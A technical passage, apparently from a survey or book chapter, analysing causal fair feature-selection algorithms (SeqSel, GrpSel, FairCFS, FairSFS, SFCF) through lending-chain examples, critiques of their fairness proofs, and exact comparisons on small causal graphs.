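Training only on the declared admissible set A guarantees justifiable fairness, but it can discard columns that would improve the predictions without doing harm. In *Fair Data Integration*, Galhotra, Shanmugam and colleagues (2020) set out to find those columns. They considered a common data management task, in which an analyst has a table containing S, A and Y and could join more columns to it from other sources. In their credit card example, gender and race are sensitive, expected monthly usage is admissible, and age and education are candidates that belong to neither group.

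The SeqSel algorithm and a faster version, GrpSel, take A as input and need no causal graph. They search for the largest set of candidate features that can be added while keeping the model fair, where fair means K-fair for K = A. This condition is weaker than justifiable fairness, but a model satisfies both if every directed path from S to Ŷ passes through A.

### The two phases

In phase one, SeqSel takes the candidates one at a time. It keeps a candidate X if it finds some subset A′ of A, possibly the empty one, for which

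X ⊥ S | A′.

Call the features it keeps C₁. In phase two, SeqSel goes back to the candidates it rejected and keeps X if

X ⊥ Y | A ∪ C₁.

Call these features C₂. The analyst then trains a model on A, C₁ and C₂, without S.

If a directed path leads from S to X without passing through A, no subset of A can block it. In faithful data, X then depends on S whichever admissible features are held fixed, so X fails phase one. A candidate that passes can therefore be influenced by S only through A, and people have agreed to allow that influence.

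SeqSel tries subsets of A because holding all of A fixed can create dependence. If sex and region both affect occupation, and occupation is admissible, region is independent of sex until occupation is held fixed. Region therefore passes phase one with the empty subset, though it would fail with all of A. Because a candidate needs to pass with only one subset, declaring more features admissible never makes another candidate fail phase one.

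The reasoning behind phase two is that a good model has no use for a feature that adds nothing about Y to what A and C₁ already provide. The test has to hold C₁ fixed as well as A, because the model will have both. (The survey by Moraffah, Sheth and colleagues (2024), *Causal Feature Selection for Responsible Machine Learning*, leaves C₁ out of its summary of this test.)

The table shows how SeqSel works on the lending chain (sex → occupation → income → repayment) for three different admissible sets, assuming its tests are always correct.

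| Admissible set | Phase | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | One | occupation and sex, nothing held fixed | dependent |
| Empty | One | income and sex, nothing held fixed | dependent |
| Empty | Two | occupation and repayment, nothing held fixed | dependent |
| Empty | Two | income and repayment, nothing held fixed | dependent |
| {occupation} | One | income and sex, nothing held fixed | dependent |
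| {occupation} | One | income and sex, given occupation | independent, keep income |
| {income} | One | occupation and sex, nothing held fixed | dependent |
| {income} | One | occupation and sex, given income | dependent |
| {income} | Two | occupation and repayment, given income | independent, keep occupation |

When A is empty, SeqSel selects no features, and the lender can only predict the average repayment rate for every applicant. This is the right result for someone who accepts no influence of sex, since both features are descendants of sex. When occupation is admissible, SeqSel adds income in phase one, and the lender gets the best predictor the chain allows. Income carries information about sex in both cases, but in the second case all of that information comes through occupation, which people accept as a route.

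GrpSel reaches the same results. With A empty, it first tests occupation and income together against sex, finds dependence, and then tests each one separately. It does the same against repayment, so it needs six tests where SeqSel needs four. With occupation admissible, income is the only candidate, so the two algorithms run identically.

### Which features are safe

Galhotra and colleagues prove a theorem about which candidates an analyst can safely add for a Bayes-optimal predictor, meaning one that has learned the true probabilities of Y given its inputs. A candidate X is safe if and only if at least one of these conditions holds:

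1. X is independent of S given some subset of A.
2. X is independent of Y given A and a set of features that are themselves independent of S given A.
3. X is not a descendant of S in the graph that remains after an intervention on A has removed every arrow into A.

In faithful data, any feature that meets condition 1 also meets condition 3, by the argument for phase one. Some features meet only condition 3, and SeqSel can miss them.

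Suppose occupation is admissible and region affects both occupation and income. The graph now contains sex → occupation ← region and region → income, besides the original chain. When nothing is held fixed, income depends on sex through occupation. Holding occupation fixed blocks that path but opens one through region, because occupation is a collider between sex and region, and region affects income. Income therefore fails phase one, and it fails phase two because it affects repayment directly. The lender ends up with occupation and region but without income, even though sex affects income only through the admissible occupation. An intervention that assigned people to occupations would cut the arrow from sex to occupation and show that income is safe.

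SeqSel and GrpSel missed one feature in a similar way in a simulated graph of 1,000 variables, and Galhotra and colleagues conclude that finding such features requires interventional data. That conclusion is too strong if region is recorded, because phase one will have kept region, and income is independent of sex once occupation and region are both held fixed. SeqSel doesn't run this test because it holds only admissible features fixed in phase one. It could soundly hold members of C₁ fixed too, because a directed path from S that avoids A can't pass through a feature that phase one correctly kept.

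If region is not recorded, independence tests can't determine whether income is safe. The recorded variables have the same conditional independences as they would if region didn't exist and sex affected income directly, but income is safe in only one of these two graphs.

When all the common causes are recorded, another remedy is to learn as much of the graph as the data allow. Observational data usually do not determine the direction of every arrow, so a feature may be a descendant of S in some of the possible graphs and not in others. Assuming no selection bias, Zuo, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Counterfactual Fairness with Partially Known Causal Graph*, prove that this ambiguity disappears if S has no causes in the graph, as is plausible for sex. In records of 395 school pupils, their method identified four descendants of sex: study time, going out, and alcohol consumption on weekdays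 and at weekends.

Their result concerns all descendants of S, but it extends to condition 3. The shortest directed path from S to X that avoids A has no shortcuts, so knowing that its first arrow points away from S is enough to determine the direction of every later arrow. The learned graph will therefore show any path from S that avoids A. When the causes of S are unknown, *Interventional Fairness on Partially Known Causal Graphs* (2024) lets an analyst use only features that are non-descendants of S in every possible graph, which is fair but may leave few features. The analyst can instead add features that are non-descendants in only some of the graphs, accepting some unfairness for better accuracy.

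Learning a graph takes many more independence tests than SeqSel does, and Chikahara (2026), in *Fairness under Graph Uncertainty*, warns that errors can accumulate across them. Chikahara also takes the admissible features as given, for example applicants' scores on physical tests when hiring for physically demanding work. The method groups the variables into clusters and learns a graph of the clusters, which takes far fewer independence tests. It then penalises the model during training for the worst unfairness that the possible cluster graphs allow, so it can reduce a feature's influence without deleting the feature.

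SeqSel's proofs, like the result of Zuo and colleagues, assume that S has no causes in the graph. If the data include a cause of S, phase one will reject it, because a parent of S depends on S no matter which other variables are held fixed. For example, phase one would reject the mother's race, which a model may use under counterfactual fairness.

### Group testing

SeqSel runs at least one phase-one test on each of its n candidates, and more if it has to try several subsets of A. Any of these tests can be wrong. Galhotra and colleagues mostly declared a dependence when the p-value fell below 0.01, so about one in a hundred tests of truly independent variables should give a false positive. With 500 harmless candidates, the analyst would lose about five useful columns.

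GrpSel uses group testing, a technique for finding a few positive cases in a large population. It first tests whether all the candidates together are independent of S given some subset of A. If they are, GrpSel keeps them all. Otherwise it splits the group at random into two halves and repeats the test on each half, down to single features. Phase two works the same way, with Y in place of S.

Suppose there are 1,024 candidates, A is empty, and exactly one candidate is biased, meaning it fails the phase-one test. GrpSel first tests all the candidates together and finds dependence. Each of the next ten rounds tests the two halves of the group that failed and clears one of them. GrpSel therefore finds the biased feature after 21 tests, while SeqSel needs 1,024. With k biased features among n candidates, the number of tests GrpSel needs grows roughly as k log n, so it saves tests only if k is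 small compared with n / log n, which is about 100 here. If every candidate were biased, GrpSel would need 2,047 tests, about twice as many as SeqSel.

The estimate of k log n is somewhat too low when A isn't empty, because GrpSel clears a group only if a single subset of A separates all of its members from S. If region affects only occupation in the earlier example of income and region, then income becomes independent of sex when occupation is held fixed, but region is independent of sex only when occupation is not held fixed. No single subset works for both, so GrpSel has to split the pair even though neither feature is biased.

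Across five real datasets, SeqSel ran between 125 and 525 tests and GrpSel between 23 and 390. GrpSel reduced the number of tests from 525 to 81 on data on German credit applicants, but only from 420 to 390 on one version of a medical expenditure survey.

Both algorithms may also have to try all 2^|A| subsets of A. Ten admissible features give 1,024 subsets, and twenty give more than a million. *Fair Data Pre-Processing with Imperfect Attribute Space* (2026) encounters the same problem in a different task, testing whether each inadmissible feature is a parent of Y. It cites empirical work in which holding at most two or three variables fixed was usually enough. With twenty admissible features, a limit of three would leave 1,351 subsets. In phase one, this limit can only make the test stricter, because a feature that needs four variables held fixed would fail it.

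Splitting groups is valid only if every group that depends on S contains a member that depends on S by itself. The faithfulness assumption guarantees this, but the assumption fails when features reveal S only in combination.

Fewer tests mean fewer false alarms, but a false alarm in phase one reduces accuracy, not fairness. Missing a real dependence is more dangerous, because both algorithms treat a failure to find dependence as proof of independence. With few records, a test may easily miss a weak influence of S, and a stricter p-value threshold makes this more likely. *Targeted Learning for Inference on Data Fairness* (2025), which chooses features by estimating how much information the outcome and group membership share once those features are known, warns that low rejection rates "do not establish conditional independence". Group testing makes a missed dependence more harmful, since a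 single one at the top level admits every candidate.

### Where the guarantee stops

The proof for phase one concerns a Bayes-optimal predictor, but the protection extends to other predictors because the argument about paths doesn't depend on how the model learns. If S can reach the model's inputs only through A, then S can reach the prediction only through A, however badly the model fits the data. An analyst can therefore use any learning method with A and C₁.

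Phase two offers no such protection. Consider the run in which income was admissible and SeqSel kept occupation. The path sex → occupation → prediction avoids income, so the model is fair only if it gives occupation no weight. Use the earlier equation for pay grade, Z = S + U_Z, where S is 1 for men and 0 for women, and let the model's score be

Ŷ = a·X + b·Z.

If an intervention sets everyone's income to x, the score becomes a·x + b·(S + U_Z). Changing sex from woman to man then changes the score by b.

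A Bayes-optimal predictor has b = 0 in this example, because occupation adds no information about repayment once income is known. *Consistent Range Approximation for Fair Predictive Modeling* (2022) states more generally that a Bayes-optimal predictor uses only MB(Y). When phase two's tests are correct, the features in C₂ lie outside the Markov blanket of Y among the columns that the model receives. Some learning methods are guaranteed to approach the optimal predictor as the data grow, so with these methods b shrinks towards zero.

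In practice, models can still use occupation for several reasons. A model too simple to fit the relation between income and repayment, like the straight-line model described earlier, will use occupation to correct some of its error. Random variation in a small sample will give b a nonzero value. Many methods also penalise large weights, which tends to spread weight over correlated features. The standard logistic regression software that Galhotra and colleagues used applies such a penalty by default, although its effect is usually slight with thousands of records.

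Galhotra and colleagues note that although C₂ may add nothing to a Bayes-optimal classifier, the classifiers people train in practice can use it to predict better. But because the optimal classifier ignores C₂, C₂ can improve only classifiers that the proof's guarantee doesn't cover. The paper also describes the selected features as safe for anyone who later builds a purely predictive classifier, which is true of C₁ but not of C₂.

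A model that gives weight to phase-two features may be only slightly unfair. The unfairness depends on the weights and on how strongly S affects the features, and the influences of several features may partly cancel. Some members of C₂ may be harmless, if they failed phase one only because of a collider like the one between sex and region. To find out how unfair the model is, however, an analyst would have to estimate what it does under intervention, which requires the causal knowledge that SeqSel was meant to do without. It seems simpler to stop after phase one, since this loses no accuracy if the predictor is optimal and keeps the guarantee if it isn't.

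The theoretical analysis also assumes that Y has no children, which suits lending decisions but not medical diagnosis from symptoms. Without children, Y has no spouses either, so its Markov blanket contains only its parents. The path argument for phase one does not need this assumption, because it concerns only the paths from S to the model's inputs.

Ling and colleagues argue that nobody has clear criteria for choosing the declared set A, and they give an example in which the same feature is unfair under one choice and fair under another. They conclude that the results are unreliable. The same thing happens in the lending chain, where SeqSel rejects income when A is empty and keeps it when occupation is admissible. But these two choices of A reflect different views on whether occupation is a proper basis for lending, so they should give different results. The objection is stronger when the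 people who declare A have no considered view about a feature and are guessing.

Ling and colleagues also object that the selected features may be unrelated to Y. Phase one does not use Y, so it would keep a column of coin tosses. An optimal predictor would not use that column, but a real one trained on few records may fit patterns in it and become less accurate. They therefore restrict the search to MB(Y) from the start and replace the declared set with the Markov blanket of S.

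## Feature selection from two Markov blankets

Ling, Wu and colleagues (2023) replace the declared set with a Markov blanket in FairCFS, the algorithm they present in *Fair Causal Feature Selection*. They do so because declared sets lack clear criteria, a problem they say gets worse as datasets grow. Salimi and colleagues regarded having users declare the set as unavoidable, writing that "only users can identify this classification", and they treat the declared set as part of the problem's definition. FairCFS users specify only the sensitive column and the target column.

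*Fair Feature Selection* (2024), the journal version of the paper, presents the two-blanket algorithm. An earlier version with the same title describes a different algorithm called FairCFS, which selects separate features for each value of the target. In that version, "fair" means fair to the target's values, and sensitive attributes play no part.

### The steps of FairCFS

FairCFS works in three steps:

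1. Find MB(Y) and MB(S) with any standard blanket algorithm.
2. Take each feature X that is in MB(Y) but not in MB(S). Keep it if X ⊥ S | MB(S).
3. Take each feature X that is in both blankets. Keep it if X ⊥ S | K for some subset K of the other members of MB(S). K may be empty.

The analyst then trains a model on the features that FairCFS kept, without S.

Suppose the lending data also record the region where people grew up, which affects both their occupation and, through the local cost of living, their repayment. Occupation affects repayment directly as well as through income, because some jobs pay irregularly. The arrows are

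sex → occupation ← region,
occupation → income → repayment,
occupation → repayment ← region.

MB(Y) contains income, occupation and region. MB(S) contains occupation, which is a child of sex, and region, which is a spouse.

| Feature | Member of | Test against sex | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | MB(Y) only | given occupation and region | independent, keep |
| Occupation | both | nothing held fixed | dependent |
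| Occupation | both | given region | dependent, drop |
| Region | both | nothing held fixed | independent, keep |

Step 3 tries subsets for the same reason that SeqSel does: region is independent of sex, but not once occupation is held fixed.

The lender is left with income and region. Without occupation, the weight on income in the model will probably change, since income is now a partial proxy for occupation.

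### What FairCFS removes

If the blankets and the tests are correct, step 2 never rejects a feature. Given MB(S), S is by definition independent of every variable outside the blanket, and step 2 tests only those variables. A feature can still fail if the test is wrong or the blanket search missed a variable. If the search had missed occupation, for instance, income would still depend on sex, and FairCFS would drop income. Step 2 can therefore help check the search, but it doesn't test whether a feature is fair.

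With perfect tests, step 3 rejects a shared feature if an arrow joins it to S and passes it otherwise. The first part follows directly because, in faithful data, the parents and children of S depend on S whatever other variables are held fixed.

The other half is the claim that every remaining member of MB(S), that is, every spouse that is not also a parent or child, passes with some subset. For region the empty subset was enough. But a spouse of S can also be a descendant of S, and then it is less obvious that a suitable subset exists. Suppose we go back to the plain lending chain and add each person's credit limit, which banks have set according to income and, unlawfully, sex:

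sex → occupation → income → repayment,
sex → credit limit ← income.

Income is now a spouse of sex, so it belongs to both blankets. It depends on sex through occupation when nothing is held fixed. It also depends on sex when occupation and the credit limit are both held fixed, because the credit limit is a collider. Income is independent of sex only when occupation alone is held fixed.

The moral graph gives another way to check d-separation, which helps to show that a suitable subset always exists. To test whether a set K d-separates S from X, we keep only S, X, the members of K and the ancestors of all of these, meaning the variables from which a chain of arrows leads to them. We then join any two remaining variables that share a remaining child, and turn all the arrows into plain lines. K d-separates S from X exactly when every path between them in the resulting graph passes through K.

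Let X be a spouse of S with no arrow between them.

1. Keep only S, X and their ancestors, join the parents of each remaining child, and turn the arrows into lines.
2. S and X are not joined in this graph. No arrow linked them originally, and the procedure joins them as parents only if a child of both remains. That child would have to be an ancestor of S or of X, which would create a cycle.
3. Let K be all the variables that are joined to S. Each of them was a parent, child or spouse of S in the original graph, so K is a subset of MB(S). By the previous step, K does not contain X.
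4. Every route from S to X has to leave S through a member of K, so K separates them. All the members of K are ancestors of S or X, so holding them fixed does not bring back any variable that the first step deleted.

In the credit-limit example, the first step deletes the credit limit and repayment, and K contains only occupation.

With perfect tests, FairCFS therefore returns

MB(Y) \ ({S} ∪ parents of S ∪ children of S).

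The procedure performs ordinary feature selection and then removes the immediate neighbours of the sensitive attribute S. Most of the procedure is unnecessary for this, because an analyst could run only the first stage of HITON-MB for S, which finds its parents and children, and subtract them from the result of a full blanket search for Y. The subset search in step 3 only repeats work that the first stage has done, and it may need up to 2^(m−1) tests for a shared feature when MB(S) has m members.

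Whether a variable is a neighbour of S depends on which other columns the data contain. In the lending chain, FairCFS keeps income because occupation stands between sex and income. If the lender had not recorded occupation, the graph of the remaining variables would be sex → income → repayment. Income would be a child of sex, and FairCFS would drop it and return nothing. The people, their incomes and the influence of sex on those incomes are the same in both cases, so a lender who wanted to use income could make FairCFS keep it just by adding occupation to the data.

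Ling and colleagues argue that their method avoids this kind of instability because a variable's blanket is unique, so a change in the conditioning set cannot turn a fair feature into an unfair one. In faithful data the blanket is unique, but only for a given set of columns.

The target can also end up in MB(S). If sex affects repayment directly, repayment is a child of sex, and the printed algorithm does not exclude it from the variables the tests condition on. A default mark on the credit file would then pass step 2, because it is independent of sex given repayment. Someone who thinks the direct effect of sex on repayment reflects discrimination may not want to accept every feature that results from that effect.

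### The fairness proof

Removing the neighbours of S leaves its more distant descendants in place, so it is natural to ask how Ling and colleagues can prove that the result is fair. They adapt an argument about SeqSel, which Galhotra, Shanmugam and colleagues (2022) give in *Causal Feature Selection for Algorithmic Fairness*, a later version of the SeqSel paper. That argument shows that if the added features pass phase one,

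P(Ŷ | do(S), do(A)) = P(Ŷ | do(A)).

This is K-fairness for K = A. The FairCFS proof puts MB(S) where A stood, and replaces the intervention on A with ordinary conditioning:

P(Ŷ | do(S), MB(S)) = P(Ŷ | MB(S)).

This equation is correct for the features that pass step 2, but it concerns only people with the same values of MB(S), which in the lending chain means people in the same occupation. However, Ling and colleagues state that the admissible set in their problem is empty. Fairness then means K-fairness with K empty, so changing S must not change the prediction's distribution when nothing else is held fixed.

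In the earlier equations for the chain, pay grade is Z = S + U_Z and income is X = 10·Z + U_X. Changing sex S from 0 to 1 therefore raises everyone's income by 10 and a score of a·X by 10a. If an intervention also sets everyone's pay grade to z, income is 10·z + U_X, and changing sex has no effect on it. The paper's proof covers the case where pay grade is held fixed, but its conclusion is about the case where pay grade can change with sex.

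An example in the paper contains the same mistake. Ling and colleagues write that if yearly income is independent of gender given gender's Markov blanket, then "its values are not influenced by gender". In the lending chain, income is independent of sex given occupation, but sex still influences income through occupation.

The paper's argument has another gap where it merges the features from step 2 with those from step 3. The lemma for merging the two groups assumes that S is separated from each model's inputs once the arrows into S are removed, with nothing held fixed. The lemmas about the two steps establish separation only when MB(S), or part of it, is held fixed. In the lending chain, sex has no incoming arrows to remove and is associated with income, so the merging lemma does not apply to the feature that FairCFS selects.

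Stating explicitly that MB(S) is held fixed would repair the proof. Suppose an intervention sets every member of MB(S). Since MB(S) includes all the children of S, the intervention erases every arrow from S to another recorded variable. If the model does not take S as an input, no directed path leads from S to the prediction, so changing S does not affect the prediction. The model is therefore K-fair for K = MB(S), and by the same reasoning for every K that contains MB(S). Salimi and colleagues would call the model justifiably fair with MB(S) as the admissible set.

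However, this argument does not depend on which features the model uses. It applies to FairCFS's selection, and equally to a model that uses occupation, the credit limit and every other column except sex. Conditioning instead of intervening does not help, because once MB(S) is fixed, the columns inside it are constant and S is independent of all the columns outside it. By this standard, a lender who only deletes the sex column is fair, although these methods were developed because deletion is not enough.

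So FairCFS has an admissible set, the blanket of S, though nobody declared it. SeqSel gives the model all the admissible features, whereas FairCFS excludes the children of S from the model but allows any influence that travels through them.

On the lending chain, this result would suit someone who considers income a proper basis for lending and occupation an improper one. But the algorithm knows nothing about income or occupation except their positions in the graph. Consider another chain with the same shape:

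race → neighbourhood → distance to the nearest bank branch → repayment.

FairCFS keeps distance to the branch as a feature for the same reason it kept income. Many people who would accept income would object to this feature, particularly if banks had avoided certain neighbourhoods because of who lived there. Being adjacent to S in the graph is a clear criterion, but it seems to have little to do with what makes a feature acceptable.

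FairCFS may still reduce disparities. Ling and colleagues report smaller gaps between groups on most of their benchmark datasets. Information about sex can't increase along a chain from sex to occupation to income, so income predicts sex no better than occupation does. This limit isn't guaranteed in other graphs. If sex affects occupation, working hours and seniority, and all three affect income, then income combines three signals about sex and could predict it better than any one of the features that FairCFS would remove.

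### FairSFS and the order of arrival

FairSFS, which Duan, Li and colleagues (2024) describe in *Fair Streaming Feature Selection*, applies the same idea to features that arrive one at a time for a fixed set of people. Duan and colleagues imagine a social media platform where 30 percent of recommended articles are about work and technology. When the platform starts using a newly arrived gender column, the share rises to 40 percent for men and falls to 20 percent for women. The researchers also object to declared sets, and add that existing fair selection methods cannot update their choices in real time.

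The algorithm maintains two sets, which both start empty. Call them B, a running estimate of MB(S), and F, the selected features. When a feature X arrives, FairSFS does the following:

1. If X depends on S given B, add X to B.
2. Otherwise, if X depends on Y given F, add X to F.
3. Go through B, and add to F any member that is independent of S with nothing held fixed and depends on Y given F.

The third step allows spouses of S to be selected. If region arrives after occupation, it depends on sex given occupation and goes into B. FairSFS then finds that region and sex are independent with nothing held fixed, and selects region if it helps to predict repayment.

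The printed algorithm never removes a feature from either set. Its results can depend on the order in which features arrive, even when every test is correct, as the lending chain shows.

| Order | Feature arriving | Test against sex | B afterwards | F afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occupation first | occupation | dependent, nothing held fixed | {occupation} | empty |
| Occupation first | income | independent, given occupation | {occupation} | {income} |
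| Income first | income | dependent, nothing held fixed | {income} | empty |
| Income first | occupation | dependent, given income | {income, occupation} | empty |

The lender can use income if occupation arrives first. If income arrives first, FairSFS puts it into B, and the third step can't recover it because income and sex are dependent unless occupation is held fixed. The lender is then left with no features. With a fixed table of data, the order of arrival is the order in which someone feeds in the columns, so reordering them could change whether a model may use income.

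Duan and colleagues include the third step because new features can change the status of old ones. Their discussion describes a broader search than their pseudocode does, one that looks for any subset of the collected features that separates a feature from S. That search would find that occupation separates income from sex, and would select income in both orders. An analyst using FairSFS should therefore check which version the software implements.

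The broader search would not remove all the order dependence, because some of it comes from the search for predictive features. Suppose the lender also records people's rent, which depends on income. If the columns arrive in the order occupation, rent, income, FairSFS selects rent because it helps to predict repayment, then selects income as well and keeps rent even though it is now redundant. If income arrives before rent, FairSFS never selects rent. Duan and colleagues criticise an older streaming method, Alpha-investing, for adding features without later checking whether the selected ones have become redundant, but their own pseudocode also lacks this check.

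FairSFS can also lose features. In the earlier credit-file example, the credit bureau's mix-up is unrelated to both sex and repayment until the default mark arrives. If the mix-up arrives first, FairSFS puts it in neither set and never tests it again. The paper describes the output as the Markov blanket of the target, but the output can include features outside the blanket and omit features that belong to it.

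At least with perfect tests, the method never admits a parent or child of S in any arrival order, because these depend on S whatever is held fixed. The order does affect which other features it admits. The fairness proof is essentially that of FairCFS with the current estimate B in place of MB(S), so it has the same weakness. The variables it holds fixed also depend on which columns have arrived.

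### SFCF and its replacement features

*Fairness-Aware Streaming Feature Selection with Causal Graphs* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2024) also starts from two blankets but removes far more features. It is aimed at settings such as fraud detection, where a bank keeps adding features because fraudsters learn to avoid the known warning signs. A new feature might be the largest or average transaction over the last ten seconds, three hours or four weeks. Zhang and colleagues want a method that requires neither domain knowledge nor a causal graph supplied in advance.

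Their algorithm, SFCF, classifies each arriving feature twice, in relation to S and in relation to Y. The classes resemble those in the older classification of features by relevance. *Irrelevant* features are independent of the variable (S or Y) when nothing is held fixed. *Redundant* features are associated with it but become independent once some set of other candidate features is held fixed. All other features are *strongly relevant*.

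Zhang and colleagues equate the strongly relevant features with the Markov blanket, which is not quite right. A spouse such as the credit bureau's mix-up belongs to the blanket, but it is independent of the target when nothing is held fixed, so SFCF classifies it as irrelevant.

SFCF then defines the inadmissible set as

MB(S) ∪ Redundant(S).

"Inadmissible" now refers to a statistical property instead of a decision by people. Together the two classes contain every feature that isn't irrelevant to S, so a feature is inadmissible exactly when it is associated with S. One test per feature, with nothing held fixed, would identify the inadmissible features without the blanket of S.

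The basic variant, SFCF-RI, removes the inadmissible features from MB(Y) and selects the rest. (The printed formula for the features to remove has a union where the text describes an intersection, and only the intersection makes sense.) Many useful predictors are likely to be associated with S, so removing the inadmissible features can greatly reduce accuracy. Zhang and colleagues therefore look for replacements among the features that were redundant for predicting Y. When SFCF classifies a feature as redundant, it records which other features made it so. If it later removes one of those, the redundant feature may become useful again.

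There are two ways to choose among these candidates:

- SFCF-AD1 adds back the candidates that are not associated with S.
- SFCF-AD2 adds back the candidates that are associated with S but redundant to it.

To see the difference, add two features to the lending chain. Region now affects income through local wages, and income affects rent:

sex → occupation → income → repayment,
region → income → rent.

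Income is the only member of MB(Y), and it makes occupation, region and rent redundant for predicting repayment. Sex is associated with occupation, income and rent, but not with region. The table lists the features each rule selects when all the tests are correct.

| Rule | Selected features |
|---|---|
| FairCFS | income |
| SFCF-RI | none |
| SFCF-AD1 | region |
| SFCF-AD2 | rent |

FairCFS and SFCF-RI treat income differently because they hold different variables fixed when they test whether it depends on sex. FairCFS holds MB(S) fixed, which amounts to allowing any influence of sex that passes through occupation, while SFCF-RI holds nothing fixed, which amounts to allowing no influence. For income, SeqSel's first phase gave the same result as FairCFS when occupation was admissible and the same result as SFCF-RI when the admissible set was empty. Declared sets leave people to choose which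 influences to allow, whereas each of these algorithms makes that choice by the same rule for every dataset.

SFCF-RI and SFCF-AD1 have a much stronger guarantee than FairCFS, although Zhang and colleagues do not put it this way. In faithful data, every descendant of S is associated with S, so a feature not associated with S is not a descendant. A model that uses only such features is counterfactually fair, by the first lemma of Kusner and colleagues, and also interventionally fair. It satisfies demographic parity too, because in faithful data features that are each independent of S are also jointly independent of it.

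Zhang and colleagues, however, set out to achieve a different kind of fairness. They formulate the task as minimising the error rate plus a penalty on the number of features, subject to a limit on violations of equalized odds. Equalized odds requires that people who repay get favourable predictions equally often in both groups, and that the same holds among people who default. The selection procedure neither computes these violations nor enforces the limit.

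An extreme case shows how the two goals can conflict. Suppose half of each sex comes from a high-wage region. All the men would repay a loan, but only the women from the high-wage region would. SFCF-AD1 selects region, and a lender approves everyone from the high-wage region and nobody else. The lender approves half of each sex, so demographic parity holds. But among people who would repay, it approves all the women and only half the men. Region and sex are independent in the whole population but dependent among people who would repay, because repayment depends on both.

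SFCF-AD2 is harder to defend. In the example, the algorithm removes income because sex influences it, then replaces it with rent, which sex influences only through income. Rent is therefore a noisy copy of income. The noise will usually weaken the influence of sex, but it also weakens the prediction, and there is no principled reason to accept rent after rejecting income. Zhang and colleagues justify the variant with their experiments, writing that "the induced adverse impact on fairness can be accepted".

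They also argue that any candidate associated with S must be redundant to S, and that AD1 and AD2 together therefore cover every possible replacement. Occupation is a counterexample. It is redundant for predicting repayment once income is known, and it is associated with sex, but it belongs to MB(S), so neither variant adds it back.

The number of features the second variant restores depends on the data. On one of the five benchmark datasets, which has 123 features, SFCF-RI selected 2 features on average, SFCF-AD1 selected 14 and SFCF-AD2 selected 104.

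## Worked comparison of the blanket rules with other causal criteria

Small graphs with explicit probabilities allow an exact comparison of the rules, without sampling error or faulty tests. The four graphs in this section contain only yes/no variables, coded 1 and 0. A variable that copies another with probability 0.9 takes the opposite value the rest of the time. In every case, the model is the most accurate one possible given the selected features, and S is not an input.

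Most of the arithmetic uses one formula. If a variable copies S with probability p, and a second variable copies the first with probability q, the second agrees with S with probability pq + (1 − p)(1 − q). When S has no causes, the gap between the groups is (2p − 1)(2q − 1), so a link that copies with probability 0.9 multiplies the gap by 0.8.

### Graph (a): the lending chain

The first graph is the familiar chain, with S = 1 for men:

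sex S → occupation Z → income X → repayment Y

Sex is a fair coin and every other variable copies the one before it with probability 0.9. FairCFS keeps income, because income is the only member of MB(Y) and is independent of sex given occupation. The best prediction is then Ŷ = X, which is right 90 percent of the time. Income agrees with sex with probability 0.9 · 0.9 + 0.1 · 0.1 = 0.82, so the lender approves 82 percent of men and 18 percent of women. Nothing in the graph causes sex, so the whole gap of 64 percentage points is an effect of sex.

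Ordinary feature selection would also have returned income. On this graph the fairness steps of FairCFS make no difference to the model.

The approval gap is larger than the gap in repayment. Men repay 75.6 percent of the time and women 24.4 percent, a difference of 0.512. A yes/no decision based on income exaggerates this difference because it treats everyone with a high income as certain to repay. If a lender instead used the estimated probabilities, 0.9 and 0.1, as scores, the average gap would be 0.512, the same as the gap in repayment.

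As before, SFCF-RI rejects income, and SeqSel accepts it only if someone has declared occupation or income itself admissible. With no features, the lender is right half the time. Path-specific fairness also depends on whether people accept the path through occupation. If they don't, the unfair effect is 0.64.

Counterfactual fairness rejects the model, but the data don't show how many people it treats unfairly. Two sets of equations fit the same probabilities:

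- In the first, chance events reverse a value one time in ten. Changing a person's sex then always changes their occupation and income, so every prediction changes.
- In the second, each link copies for certain 80 percent of the time and tosses a fair coin otherwise. Changing sex changes income only if both links copy, which happens for 0.8 · 0.8 = 64 percent of people.

Any equations that fit these data give a figure from 64 to 100 percent. Plečko and Bareinboim prove more generally that observational data do not determine effects on single individuals, even when the graph is known, except in degenerate cases such as a missing path.

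Kusner and colleagues would try to recover some information by predicting from the background factors behind income. With the first set of equations, these factors reduce to whether a person's income matches their sex. A model based on this is counterfactually fair and satisfies demographic parity, but it is useless for predicting repayment because people repay half the time whether or not their income matches their sex.

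### Graph (b): a common cause

In the second graph the sensitive attribute has a cause:

religion S ← place of origin U → repayment Y

Zuo and colleagues mention place of origin as a cause of religion. This example assumes that it also affects repayment, through local wages. Let U be the region of origin, with two equally likely values. Religion takes the value of U with probability 0.8, and repayment does so with probability 0.9.

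Both blankets contain only U. FairCFS drops U because it is a parent of S and no other variable can separate them. SFCF-RI also drops U, as does SeqSel unless someone has declared it admissible. Without U, accuracy falls from 0.9 to 0.5, while a lender who used only religion would reach 0.74.

Yet a model with Ŷ = U is counterfactually fair, because place of origin is not a descendant of religion. If an intervention changed everyone's religion, the lender would still approve the same people. The model also satisfies path-specific fairness, whichever paths count as unfair, because no directed path leads from religion to the prediction.

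Demographic parity fails, with approval rates of 80 and 20 percent. Religion has zero total effect here, so the whole gap of 0.6 is spurious. In graph (a), the total effect was 0.64 and the spurious part was zero.

When the admissible set is empty, as Ling and colleagues assume, intervening on S must not change the distribution of the predictions. FairCFS keeps income in graph (a) even though income fails this requirement, and drops place of origin in graph (b) even though that feature meets it.

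A better algorithm of the same type could not solve the problem. Reverse one arrow to get

S → U → Y

with the same copying probabilities and S a fair coin. This would be the right graph if, say, people moved to a region because of their religion. Among 1,000 people, either graph leads us to expect 360 for whom all three variables equal 1, and the other combinations match as well. Both graphs are faithful to the data, but Ŷ = U is counterfactually fair in one and unfair in the other. A rule that looks only at the data must treat the two cases alike, so it will be wrong about one of them.

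Dropping U may have been right. If place of origin joins religion on the list of sensitive attributes, as Kusner and colleagues would recommend, a counterfactually fair model can't use it either, and it then agrees with the blanket rules. But someone has to decide to treat a cause as sensitive, and that won't suit every cause. In Plečko and Bareinboim's graph of the COMPAS data, age and race share unmeasured causes. No recorded variable separates them, so FairCFS would treat age as a neighbour of race and drop it. Salimi and colleagues declared age admissible for the same data.

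### Graph (c): a department and its admission rate

The third graph extends the simplified Berkeley example with the admission rate that each department plans for the year:

sex S → department D → planned rate R → admission Y

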